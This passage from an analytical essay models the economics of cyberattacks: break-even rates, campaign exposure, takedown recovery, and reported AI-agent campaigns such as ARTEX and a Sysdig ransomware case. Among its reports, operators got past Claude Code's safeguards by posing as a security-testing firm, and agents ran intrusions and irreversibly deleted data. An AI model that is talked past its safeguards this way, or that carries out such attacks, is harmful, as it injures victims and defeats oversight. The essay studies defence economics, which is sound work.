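One objection to this view is that the easiest victims may have little worth taking. Many of Mirai's devices were in regions whose computers are considered low-quality on the black market, and Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that there may have been few ways to make money from them. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, argues that criminals generally find it much harder to turn access into money than to get access. For example, banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", somebody who receives the money and sends it on in a way the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the thief may have thousands of working passwords but nobody to move the money.

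Hijacked computers are worth even less. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At a net gain of 15 cents and a density of 1%, an attacker breaks even when each attempt costs about 0.15 cents. Mirai could keep its costs that low because it ran on other people's devices. An agent that costs $5 per attempt would lose money on such computers even if every attempt succeeded. At a density of 1%, it would need a net gain of $495 from each victim to break even.

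This objection limits how far cheap agents widen the pool of victims, but it doesn't increase what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. A less valuable victim lowers *G* and so raises the break-even density. Some attackers also find ways to make use of low-value victims. Ransomware gangs sell files back to the owner, who may value them far more than any other buyer would. Mirai's operators combined many devices that were nearly worthless individually, and in September 2016 used them to flood the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about 35 times the size of the average attack on that site.

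*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, uses the same economics to explain why so many apparently easy victims escape. Florêncio and Herley point out that somebody who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average across all of them, whereas security advice often assumes that an attacker will find and use a person's weakest point. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so knowing it may occasionally open a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so people with terrible passwords are often safe.

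That safety depends on what the search costs. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to find each name, or about $1.20 of work at the American minimum wage, and one name in 10,000 opens an account from which the thief can remove $1,000. A million names would cost $1.2 million and bring in $100,000. If an agent could find each name for five cents, the search would cost $50,000 and the thief would make a profit. These numbers are invented, and the thief would still need mules. But many people may be safe because a person's time costs too much, and agents could remove that protection without finding any new weakness.

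### Competition for the same victims

Rival attackers can make cheap attempts too. Herley notes that an attack that reaches millions of people alerts both defenders and criminals who might copy it. After Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers, which suggests many competing operators. Mirai shut down rival programs on the devices it infected. Mirai attacks also targeted 47 of the 484 server addresses from which operators sent commands.

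Competition can cancel the benefit of cheaper attempts. In the earlier example, cutting the attempt cost from $50 to $5 lowered the break-even density from 9.1% to 1.0%. If competition from new attackers then cut the net gain from $500 to $50, the break-even density would return to 9.1% (5/55). Rivals can also use up viable victims, so that an attacker needs more tries to find each one. Herley calculates that the number of victims an attacker can profitably reach falls faster than the density of viable victims.

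Falling profits don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. Herley argued in a 2010 paper that mass attackers can respond to lower prices by attacking more people, because reaching another person costs them very little. Spammers who earn less from each email can send more emails. An attacker who pays for each victim, such as one whose agents use $5 of tokens per attempt, cannot make up for lower prices this way. If competition drives the value of a success below the cost of finding one, that attacker has to find cheaper agents, choose victims more carefully or look for richer ones.

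## The view that one failure can end a whole campaign

Mirai's operators could ignore trillions of failed probes because a failed login at one camera did not warn the owner of the next. Other attackers may not be able to ignore their failures. If defenders can learn from a failure at one company how to stop the same attack everywhere, an attacker with thousands of targets can lose all of them at once. In that case, trying more targets also increases the risk of getting caught.

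No single writer makes this argument in full. Part of it comes from Schechter and Smith, who describe a thief who uses a secret flaw to attack many victims and can expose it at any one of them. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, adds that large automated attacks on a given target today "typically all fail or all succeed". The rest comes from people who have stopped campaigns or measured how quickly the attackers came back.

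### How one failure reaches other targets

A failure against one target can affect the attacker's other targets if the software maker then releases a patch, a repair for all of its customers. Defenders can also share warning signs, such as the address of a server that the attacker uses or a distinctive piece of code. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) gives an example. The makers of Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit that criminals could rent, padded its code with motivational comments. Barracuda's analysts recognised the kit's code in a new phishing campaign by its comments, which all began with the word "success".

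Police and internet companies can seize or block the web addresses and servers that an attacker uses against every victim. The shared blacklists did this on a small scale by blocking Storm's hijacked computers one at a time. An arrest can stop everything a person was running, although partners still free may carry on.

AI agents add another way for a failure to spread. A company that rents out a model may see one customer's requests about hundreds of targets, while each target sees only the attempt against itself. If the company closes the account, the attacker loses access to the model for all the targets. This can't happen to an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines.

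### A thousand attempts that fail together

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 companies and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the attacker breaks into 100 companies on average, and almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose all 1,000 companies run the same software with the same settings, so the attack works on all of them or on none. If the chance that it works is still 10%, the average is still 100 victims, but the attacker breaks into all 1,000 companies 10% of the time and none of them the other 90%.

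This matters most to an attacker who can afford only one campaign. At $5 per attempt, the campaign costs $5,000, and nine times out of ten the attacker gets nothing for it. Real campaigns probably fall somewhere in between. If the companies are split evenly among ten products, each with its own 10% chance of being vulnerable, the chance of no victims falls to 35%.

The comparison assumes, however, that the attacker pays for all 1,000 attempts before looking at any results. If an attack works on either all the targets or none of them, the attacker learns which from the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the attacker can stop, having lost $5, and try a different attack on a different product. Ten such tries cost $50 and give a 65% chance of finding an attack that works. Identical defences can therefore save a careful attacker money, as long as nobody notices the failed tries.

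### How many victims before exposure

Suppose now that somebody might notice. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a chance *h* of exposing the whole campaign, after which nothing works any more. Any given attempt then ends the campaign with probability (1 − *p*)*h*, so the campaign lasts 1/((1 − *p*)*h*) attempts on average. A fraction *p* of attempts succeed, which makes the expected number of victims

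*p*/((1 − *p*)*h*).

If *p* is 10% and *h* is 0.1%, the attacker can expect about 111 victims. If *h* is 1%, the attacker can expect about 11, and about half of such campaigns would end with fewer than eight victims.

The formula doesn't depend on how many targets there are, provided the attacker doesn't run out of them. With *h* at 1%, an attacker gets about 11 victims whether the list has 10,000 companies or 10 million. Cheaper attempts don't help either, because the campaign ends long before the attacker runs out of money.

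Attackers who fail nearly every time are especially vulnerable if one failure can end the campaign. If the success rate *p* and the chance *h* that a failure leads to exposure are both 1%, the campaign averages about one victim. At the same success rate, an attacker could average 111 victims only if no more than about one failure in 11,000 led to exposure. Storm's operators made one sale for every 12.4 million emails, so they would have averaged less than one sale if one failed email in 10 million had ended the campaign.

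Successful attempts can expose a campaign too. If *h* is 0.1% and each success also has a 1% chance of exposing the whole campaign, the expected number of victims falls from 111 to about 53. In both of the best-known cases, defenders learned about the campaign from targets it had already compromised.

### WannaCry and the unregistered domain

WannaCry was ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself. It began spreading on the morning of May 12, 2017, and Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, accidentally stopped it that afternoon. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins describes coming back from lunch to find reports of attacks on health service systems all over Britain. He got a copy of the program, ran it on a test machine and saw it try to connect to an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain, as he had done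 with several thousand others over the previous year, because this often lets researchers track infected machines.

New infections stopped worldwide, but Hutchins didn't know that yet. An employee who had looked at the code told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption, while another researcher said the opposite. To find out, Hutchins ran the program again with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the domain, the program encrypted his test files.

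Every copy of WannaCry tried to contact the domain before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins thinks its creators were trying to hide from researchers. Some sandboxes answer every request a program makes, so an answer from a domain that doesn't exist suggests that the program is in one. Once the domain did exist, every copy behaved as if it were in a sandbox. TechCentral reports data from the company Kryptos showing that this blocked about 100 million later infection attempts.

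WannaCry was a clear case of shared failure, since every copy contained the same mistake and a defender needed to find it only once. But the mistake was also easy to correct. Registering the domain had stopped only one version, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the domain check and release the program again. He urged everybody to install Microsoft's patch before that happened, because only patching would protect a computer from the next version.

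### SolarWinds and the second phone

In 2020, Russian hackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. About 18,000 customers received the software, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The DOJ Detected the SolarWinds Hack 6 Months Earlier Than First Disclosed*. The hackers went further into far fewer of them: nine US government agencies and roughly 100 other victims, according to CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*.

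One victim was FireEye, a security company whose chief executive described the discovery to Congress (Mandia (2021), *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). In late November, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out, and Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes Mandia as saying it was at first a "severity-zero alert". But FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered a new phone.

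More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation, and they eventually took apart the SolarWinds software and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published warning signs the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to switch the backdoor off, using a feature the hackers had built into it. The hackers lost a way into thousands of networks within weeks of FireEye noticing one suspicious phone.

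Yet the US Justice Department had seen strange traffic from a server running Orion in late May, about six months before FireEye's discovery, but didn't understand what it meant, according to the Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). The security firm Volexity had also come across the campaign before FireEye did, according to *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (Dissent, 2023), which draws on the same reporting. A detection can end a campaign only if somebody traces it to something the victims have in common. If defenders notice 1% of failed attempts but trace only a tenth of those to the shared cause, *h* is 0.1%, and the attacker can expect 111 victims instead of 11.

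Exposure also came too late for many victims. Mandia told Congress that switching off the backdoor did not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. The hackers could no longer use it on new victims, but they kept what they had already stolen and, for a while, some of their access.

### An agent and 25,209 servers

An AI-run campaign in May 2026 failed against every target it tried, but the failures did the attacker very little harm. *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructs the campaign from the agent's own logs. The operator, based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, gave orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did the rest, including choosing targets and downloading attack code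 published by others.

On May 7 the agent started with Langflow, a tool for automating work, and found 84 servers running it. One seemed vulnerable, but the attack required either of two settings, and this server had neither. The agent concluded that the number of Langflow servers it could break into was "probably 0" and looked for a more common product. After comparing ten families of products, it chose n8n, a similar tool with 25,209 servers in China alone.

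The agent sampled about 100 of these and checked the version on roughly 40. Most didn't respond, but three were running vulnerable versions. The attack on n8n needed a web form that accepted file uploads without a login, and all the forms the agent found required one. It scanned more than 50 other servers, found no open forms, and hadn't broken into anything by the time the log ended.

The two products had different protections, but within each product the agent kept encountering the same one. This resembles the example in which an attack works on all 1,000 companies or on none. The agent responded much as a careful attacker would, testing a few servers and quickly giving up on Langflow. Unit 42 estimates that in minutes it did target selection that would have taken a human hundreds of hours. Nothing in the report suggests that any server's owner noticed the failures or warned the others.

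Some of the 25,209 servers may still have been vulnerable. If 2% of them, or about 500, had been open to the attack, a random sample of 100 would have had a 13% chance of including none of them. Unit 42 calls the margin of failure narrow because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

The agent exposed the operator by mistake. When told to start a file server, it started one in the operator's home directory, which put the attack tools, passwords for AI services, target lists and logs on the open internet. Unit 42's researchers found them there and shared their findings with other security companies. The researchers also learned from the files that the operator had carried out attacks by hand that were more successful than the agent's, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers at others.

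OpenAI had meanwhile banned an account that it believes belonged to this operator, after its models refused requests and the user kept sending more. The ban probably did little to hinder the operator, since the agent ran on DeepSeek's model and the operator had set up several other Chinese models. An account ban is a serious loss only if the attacker has no good substitute for the model.

### Changing the attack

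An attacker whose agent can switch products in minutes has a way to keep one failure from ending the whole campaign. If attempts fail together because they are alike, the attacker can vary them. Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 companies. If the attacker uses the same attack on all of them, and it has a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting no victims is 90%. If the attacker instead uses 50 separate attacks on 20 companies each, and each attack has an independent 10% chance of working, that chance falls to 0.5%.

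Agents can already vary their methods inside a single network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker's agents each took on a different layer of one company's defences. Together they used more than 50 known techniques and did work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. This is evidence of variety against one victim, but it doesn't show that agents can find a different way into each of a thousand companies. The DeepSeek agent relied on published attacks and had to give up on both products it tried to attack.

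Variety also protects only the parts of a campaign that vary. Fifty different attacks may still depend on one AI account, one set of servers or one person's bank account. The file server that exposed the DeepSeek operator would have done so no matter how many methods the agent had used.

### How quickly attackers return

Attackers can also rebuild after exposure. If rebuilding costs them *R*, including the income they lose meanwhile, each failed attempt carries an expected loss of *hR*, which replaces the failure loss in the break-even formula. If *h* is 0.1% and *R* is $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per failure, the same amount that raised the invented mass attacker's break-even success rate from 1% to 10%. If *R* is only $5,000, the expected loss is $5 and the break-even rate is about 2%.

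The most detailed evidence on rebuilding concerns "booters", websites that customers pay to knock other websites offline with floods of traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked 48 large booters after police seized their domains in December 2022. Twenty-five came back, after a median of 19 hours, and the other 23 never did. In May 2023 police seized the domains of 11 booters, including nine whose domains they had seized before. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

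Booter operators whose domains were seized could buy new ones in minutes, but the new sites got 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Customers apparently found other ways to attack, though. The first round of seizures cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most, and the second round had almost no effect.

The phishing kit Tycoon 2FA seems to have recovered even faster by one measure. Police and companies seized 330 of its domains on March 4, 2026. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* found that activity dropped to a quarter of its earlier level for two days and then returned to normal. Nobody had reported any arrests. Barracuda, whose data comes from different customers, concluded that the Tycoon 2FA service had declined while its code and users spread to rival kits. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse,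 branch into new attacks* reported 885 attempts in the month before the seizure, 1,470 from then to the end of March, and 631 in April. But Okta had counted 11,199 in July 2025, so most of the decline in its figures came before the seizure.

Other operations took longer to return. Trend Micro found that Lumma Stealer, a program for stealing passwords and other data, was rebuilding within weeks of a takedown in May 2025 and had returned to its usual number of targets by July. Activity fell again that autumn after someone published the identities of its alleged core members, and many customers left for rivals. Trend Micro saw activity rising again from late October. DanaBot, originally a program for stealing from bank accounts, reappeared about six months after police dismantled it, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

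Ransomware gangs are less certain to come back. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 actions against them, including arrests, sanctions and seizures of the websites where gangs publish stolen data. In 12 cases the gang had already stopped or changed its name. In the other 17, it carried on eight times, stopped seven times and took a new name twice. Where the authorities combined a website seizure with arrests, the gang stopped in three cases out of four. Arrests alone were less effective. The gang Cl0p listed 66 victims before police arrested six people in June 2021, and it listed 464 afterwards.

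LockBit was the exception among those four. It had a new leak site within days of its takedown in February 2024. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 claimed victims by mid-May, but at least 48 of them were old victims listed again. That leaves at most 106 new ones, compared with 268 in the same period a year earlier. *Inside LockBit* (2025) found that LockBit's affiliates, the criminals who carry out break-ins with its tools, adopted new capabilities within weeks.

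The collapse of a ransomware gang is a real loss for the people who ran it, but it may not make victims much safer. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, recommends judging an intervention's effect on one group separately from its effect on ransomware as a whole, and the two can be very different. Google Cloud reports that LockBit and several other large gangs have collapsed or shrunk in recent years, but that others took their place and the number of victims listed on leak sites reached a record in 2025.

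Nearly all of this evidence is about criminals who sell services to other criminals, and much of what they lost was customers. An attacker who runs AI agents for their own profit has no customers to lose, so a takedown might only mean replacing servers and accounts and losing a few days' income, which would make *R* small. Being identified could do much more harm, since the DeepSeek operator can replace a server more easily than regain anonymity.

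## The view that mass and targeted attacks are merging

A ransomware attack often begins as a mass campaign and ends as a targeted intrusion. The gang first breaks in wherever it can, with little regard for whose network it is. Then it chooses a victim and does work that is useful only against that company, such as mapping its network, finding its backups and copying its most damaging files. If the company notices at that point, the gang loses more work than it would in one failed attempt to break in.

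Some researchers expect AI to further blur the difference between mass and targeted attacks. Criminals could use language models to study each of a thousand victims as closely as a spy studies one ministry, and spies could use agents to try to break into hundreds of organisations at once. An attacker who works this way might lose little from most failures but a lot from a few.

### From any company to one company

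Coveware helps victims of cyber extortion respond and negotiate. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the cases it handled from April to June 2026. By its account, smaller companies are more likely to be breached through unpatched software and compromised remote access, weaknesses that anyone scanning the internet can find. Once inside, the attackers mostly worked by hand. They moved between machines in 76% of cases and stole data in 76%.

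Some attackers choose their target before they try to get in. The Silent Ransom Group phones law firm staff while pretending to be IT support, and Coveware says the group has also sent people into law offices to copy files. Anyone who walks into an office to do this risks arrest on the first try.

The hands-on stage gives defenders time to react, but how much time varies widely. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports a case from the security company Kaspersky in which attackers broke into educational institutions, looked around for about a day and then went quiet for two weeks. They then installed an AI agent, which needed three to four days to take over the accounts that control the whole network. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* cites several cases from Microsoft in which a group with AI agents went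 from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

If defenders had a 5% chance per day of catching an intruder (an invented figure), the slow attackers would stay undetected for 18 days in about 40% of cases, and the fast ones would stay undetected for three hours in more than 99%. The real gap is probably smaller, because an agent working quickly produces more activity that defenders can detect.

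### What each stage puts at risk

The break-even rule shows why a gang can be careless at the start of an attack and should be careful at the end. Suppose criminals trade access to companies at fixed prices of $2,000 for control of one machine and $50,000 for control of the whole network. A gang that then steals and locks the company's files collects $200,000 on average, counting victims who refuse to pay.

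| Stage | Attempt cost | Failure loss | Gain from success | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | $5 | $0 | $2,000 | 0.25% |
| Taking over the network | $3,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | 10% |
| Stealing and locking the files | $10,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | 30% |

The gain at each stage is the increase in the value of what the gang holds, and the loss from failure is the value of the access it already had. That loss accounts for most of the break-even rate at the last stage. If the gang kept control of the network after a failed attempt to lock the files, the rate would be 10,000/150,000, or about 7%.

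The prices are invented, but the $200,000 is realistic. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents from July to September 2026 ended without a payment and that the average payment was about $1.03 million, which works out to roughly $205,000 per incident. The median payment was $400,000, so a gang with few victims would often earn much less than the average suggests.

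A market for access also limits the failure loss. However long a gang spent taking over a network, it loses no more than $50,000 when the defenders throw it out, because it can buy control of a similar network for that price. This limit doesn't apply to a spy who needs access to a particular foreign ministry, because a similar network is no substitute. If agents made access so plentiful that the price fell to $10,000, the gang's last threshold would fall from 30% to 10%. Cheap agents could therefore make even the hands-on stage more like a mass campaign, provided the gang doesn't care which company it robs.

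### How often victims stop the attack or refuse to pay

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, in 17 countries, that had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. The survey ran from January to March 2026. Forty-one percent of the organisations stopped the attack before any data was encrypted, 56% had data encrypted, and 2% faced extortion without encryption. The largest organisations stopped 46% of attacks before encryption, compared with 34% for the smallest.

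A 56% success rate is well above the hypothetical gang's 30% threshold, but the survey covers only organisations that knew ransomware had hit them. A company that closed a stolen account in the first hour may never have learned what the intruder was planning, so the survey probably undercounts how often gangs lose access.

The survey also suggests that many attacks succeed despite being detected. In 61% of cases the victim's firewall identified the attack before the ransomware ran, yet the attackers still encrypted data in half of those cases. When the firewall missed the attack entirely, they encrypted data 71% of the time. Sophos sells firewalls, and organisations with better firewalls may have better defences generally, so the difference may overstate the effect of the warnings.

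Estimates of how many victims pay differ because researchers count different victims. In the Sophos survey, 48% of the organisations that had data encrypted paid, or about 27% of all those surveyed. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Among Coveware's clients, 19% paid in the second quarter of 2026, as a Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp in *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), and 15% paid when the attackers had only stolen data. These clients had already hired specialist help, which may make them less likely to pay.

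Victims' refusals to pay affect the last stage as much as detection does. If only half as many victims paid, the hypothetical gang would collect $100,000 on average and its threshold would double to 60%, so it would usually do better to sell the network. Yet refusals have not reduced the number of attacks that gangs advertise. Help Net Security reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record.

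### Extortion without the hands-on stage

Some gangs have tried to avoid working inside each victim's network. Cl0p buys a secret flaw in a product that many companies use to store or transfer files, steals from as many of them as possible before anyone notices, and tries to extort each one. The gang often never enters the victim's own network, so it has little to lose at any one company. It can still lose the use of the flaw, and it reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars for the one in its first such campaign.

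Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of the more than 100 victims of Cl0p's 2021 campaign paid. In the gang's largest campaign, in 2023, it reached 2,000 to 3,000 organisations and about 2.5% paid. That is 50 to 75 payments, compared with about 25 in 2021, so the larger number of victims made up for the lower payment rate. But in 2024, Cl0p hit several hundred organisations and Coveware recorded no payments.

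The data in that campaign was not very sensitive. In 2025 Cl0p stole more valuable files, but most of the companies it stole from couldn't tell what it had taken. These companies were among the least willing of all Cl0p's victims to negotiate. Victims had learned that paying doesn't remove the duty to report a breach or guarantee that the thieves delete anything. A gang that skips the hands-on stage risks less, but its victims have less reason to pay because their computers still work. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption.

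Others see a lasting advantage in theft alone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), a Nord Security researcher says it lets one group hit many victims at once with far less effort. Evidence from gangs so far suggests that mass and targeted attacks are separating at least as much as they are merging. Coveware's *insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) contrasts selective groups that pursue large, prominent victims with Akira, a gang that attacks companies of every size, demands lower ransoms and gets paid more often than average.

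### Tailoring each attack with language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will undo the separation between mass and targeted attacks. Ordinary mass attackers look for a flaw in software that millions of people use and then do the same thing to every victim. A language model could instead read what is on each victim's computer and then decide what to do. It could also find thousands of easy flaws in products that human attackers would not bother to examine because each has only a few thousand users.

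To test the first idea, Carlini and colleagues gave a model the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, the model found material that a criminal could use for blackmail, including signs that an executive was having an affair with another employee. This shows that a model can do the reading, which used to be the expensive part, but not that anybody would pay. The researchers consider their attacks practical with the models of early 2025, but concede that some were still too expensive to use widely.

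Tailoring would matter most in setting how much to demand from each victim. Suppose nine people would each pay up to $20 to keep something private and a tenth would pay up to $200. A criminal who demands the same sum from everybody collects at most $200, whether the demand is $20 or $200. A criminal who knows what each person would pay collects $380. The extra $180 works out to $18 per person, which is hardly enough to hire somebody to read thousands of messages but leaves a profit if an AI agent can do it for $5 per person.

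If all the payments were a thousand times larger, the knowledge would be worth $18,000 per victim, enough to pay a person to study each one. Gangs that attack companies already seem to do this. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Language models would therefore change less for large companies than for households and small firms, which have so far had too little money to be worth studying.

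The second idea would make an attacker's attempts less likely to all fail at once, because they would rely on different flaws. An attacker can reach as many people through a thousand flaws, each in a different product with a thousand users, as through one flaw in a product with a million users. But when one of the smaller products is fixed, the attacker loses only a thousandth of the potential victims.

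Tailoring an attack takes more work per victim, and that work is wasted if the attack fails. But preparation adds much to the failure loss only if it is hard to repeat. An agent that spent $5 studying one victim can spend another $5 on the next. The Drift thieves spent months on in-person meetings, which would have been hard to repeat even with a language model.

### Thirty targets and a few successes

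In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying operation that fits the view better than ransomware does. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic, the group ran several targeted intrusions at the same time and succeeded in a small number of cases.

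The operators got past the model's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a security company running tests. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that 80–90% of the work was then done without direct human control. The article also quotes a sceptic, Michal Wozniak, who regards the episode as advanced automation and thinks Anthropic exaggerated it. Which description is right matters little to how much the operators lose when an attack fails, because in either case software did work on thirty targets that would otherwise have taken up their own time.

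If each intrusion had a 10% chance of success, thirty independent attempts would breach three organisations on average, and at least one 96% of the time. A spy who wanted one particular bank would still have only a 10% chance of breaching it. The operators chose their targets, but Anthropic does not say whether they needed all of them or would have settled for any three.

The operation's weak point was that every intrusion ran through accounts at one company. According to Information Security Buzz, Anthropic spent ten days banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. Errors in the model's output, such as made-up login details and public data presented as secret, had slowed the operators somewhat, but the bans removed the tool they were using in every intrusion.

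### Two hundred targets in eleven days

A group that doesn't depend on an American provider can avoid that weakness. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program for authorised security testing. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. ARTEX can run on many models, and CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a Chinese group that the security company calls Vapor Panda ran it mainly on DeepSeek's model. In the 11 days from October 17, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

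How often the group succeeded depends on what counts as success. Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, about 4.5% of the 200 targets, where the group installed a backdoor. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike counted about 70% of the targets as compromised, either definitely or with moderate confidence. The lower figure includes only confirmed cases, so the true number of deep intrusions may be higher. The gap may also mean that the agents got into many networks but went further in only a few, as ransomware gangs do.

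The attempts cost a state very little. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. At the $1 per million tokens that Heelan paid for a different model, those tokens would cost $1,400. If every target had required as many, the whole campaign would have cost $280,000, or about $31,000 for each of the nine confirmed intrusions. The actual cost was probably far lower, because most targets are unlikely to have required so many tokens, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* notes that the group may have saved money by running models on its own servers.

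The attackers seem to have lost little else when an attempt failed. The agents used familiar techniques, so a failure could not reveal a secret flaw, and anybody could still get copies of ARTEX after its author withdrew it. When one route into a network failed, the agents tried another, so one mistake evidently did not end the operation at these targets. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the agents pursued several routes in parallel, through websites, cloud services and email systems.

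But the campaign also included a conventional targeted intrusion, against a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent files that had come from that organisation years earlier, including keys that apparently nobody had changed since 2022. The agent used them to read mailboxes and reach the internal network. If the Greek defenders had noticed and changed the keys, the group could not have made up for the loss by trying a 201st organisation, because the keys worked nowhere else.

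Vapor Panda also suffered a failure that affected all its targets. Its control server sometimes exposed the group's tools, target files and agent transcripts (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026), and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. This could have let defenders warn many victims at once. But Kapko described the campaign as still active on October 30, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings.

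Human attention may be the resource the group most needs to conserve. An operator stepped in at important decisions, and iTnews cites a Google analyst who had seen no evidence of hacking without human involvement. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that a human attacker typically managed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. If the operator still has to make those decisions, a late failure wastes some of that person's time, though much less than in a manual intrusion.

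Criminals have adopted the same program with mixed results. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports on a cryptocurrency campaign that the security company Check Point reconstructed from an exposed ARTEX database. The operator set 292 objectives and gave no instructions after that. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* puts the cost of such operations at a few hundred dollars, so this attacker lost very little. But even if every break-in had succeeded, the campaign would not have been profitable, because the agents couldn't turn a break-in into money.

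### An agent that threw away the key

The security company Sysdig captured what it considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from beginning to end. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, reconstructs it from more than 600 pieces of code that the agent sent. The agent entered through a server running Langflow, which the DeepSeek agent had also tried in May, and searched the server for passwords. It then attacked its real target, a production database server on a separate machine, possibly belonging to a different organisation.

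 The origin of the password it used there is unknown.

The agent recovered quickly from its mistakes. After one login failed, it found the cause and had a working fix 31 seconds later. Nobody locked the account or cut the connection, so the agent could retry on a live system much as it could in a sandbox. The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

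But the agent had generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. It belongs to a real wallet, and Clark cannot tell whether the operator controls it or the model reproduced it from its training data. If the model reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

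The agent could retry a login, but it could not restore the deleted originals or recover the lost key. This permanent loss was its worst failure, and it had nothing to do with detection. For a gang, such a mistake could also undermine later attacks, because future victims have less reason to pay once they hear that paying doesn't recover the files.

Two details limit what the case shows about real victims. Clark mentions that the agent saved a file "inside the jail" and responded to text planted for it to find, which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy. A decoy's owner wants to watch intruders, so they can make mistakes there safely. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* also notes that the agent did not carry out every step itself. However, Callahan (2026), in *The Ransomware That Runs Itself*, reports that the same actor later returned to the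 same environment with a new tool, so the attacker did not treat the first operation as a final chance.

### Whether a spy with 200 targets needs any one of them

If Vapor Panda would have accepted access to any government or defence company, it was effectively running a mass campaign. With a 4.5% chance at each of 200 independent targets, the chance of getting into none of them is about one in 10,000. If it needed one particular ministry, its chance was 4.5%, and trying the other 199 targets did not raise it.

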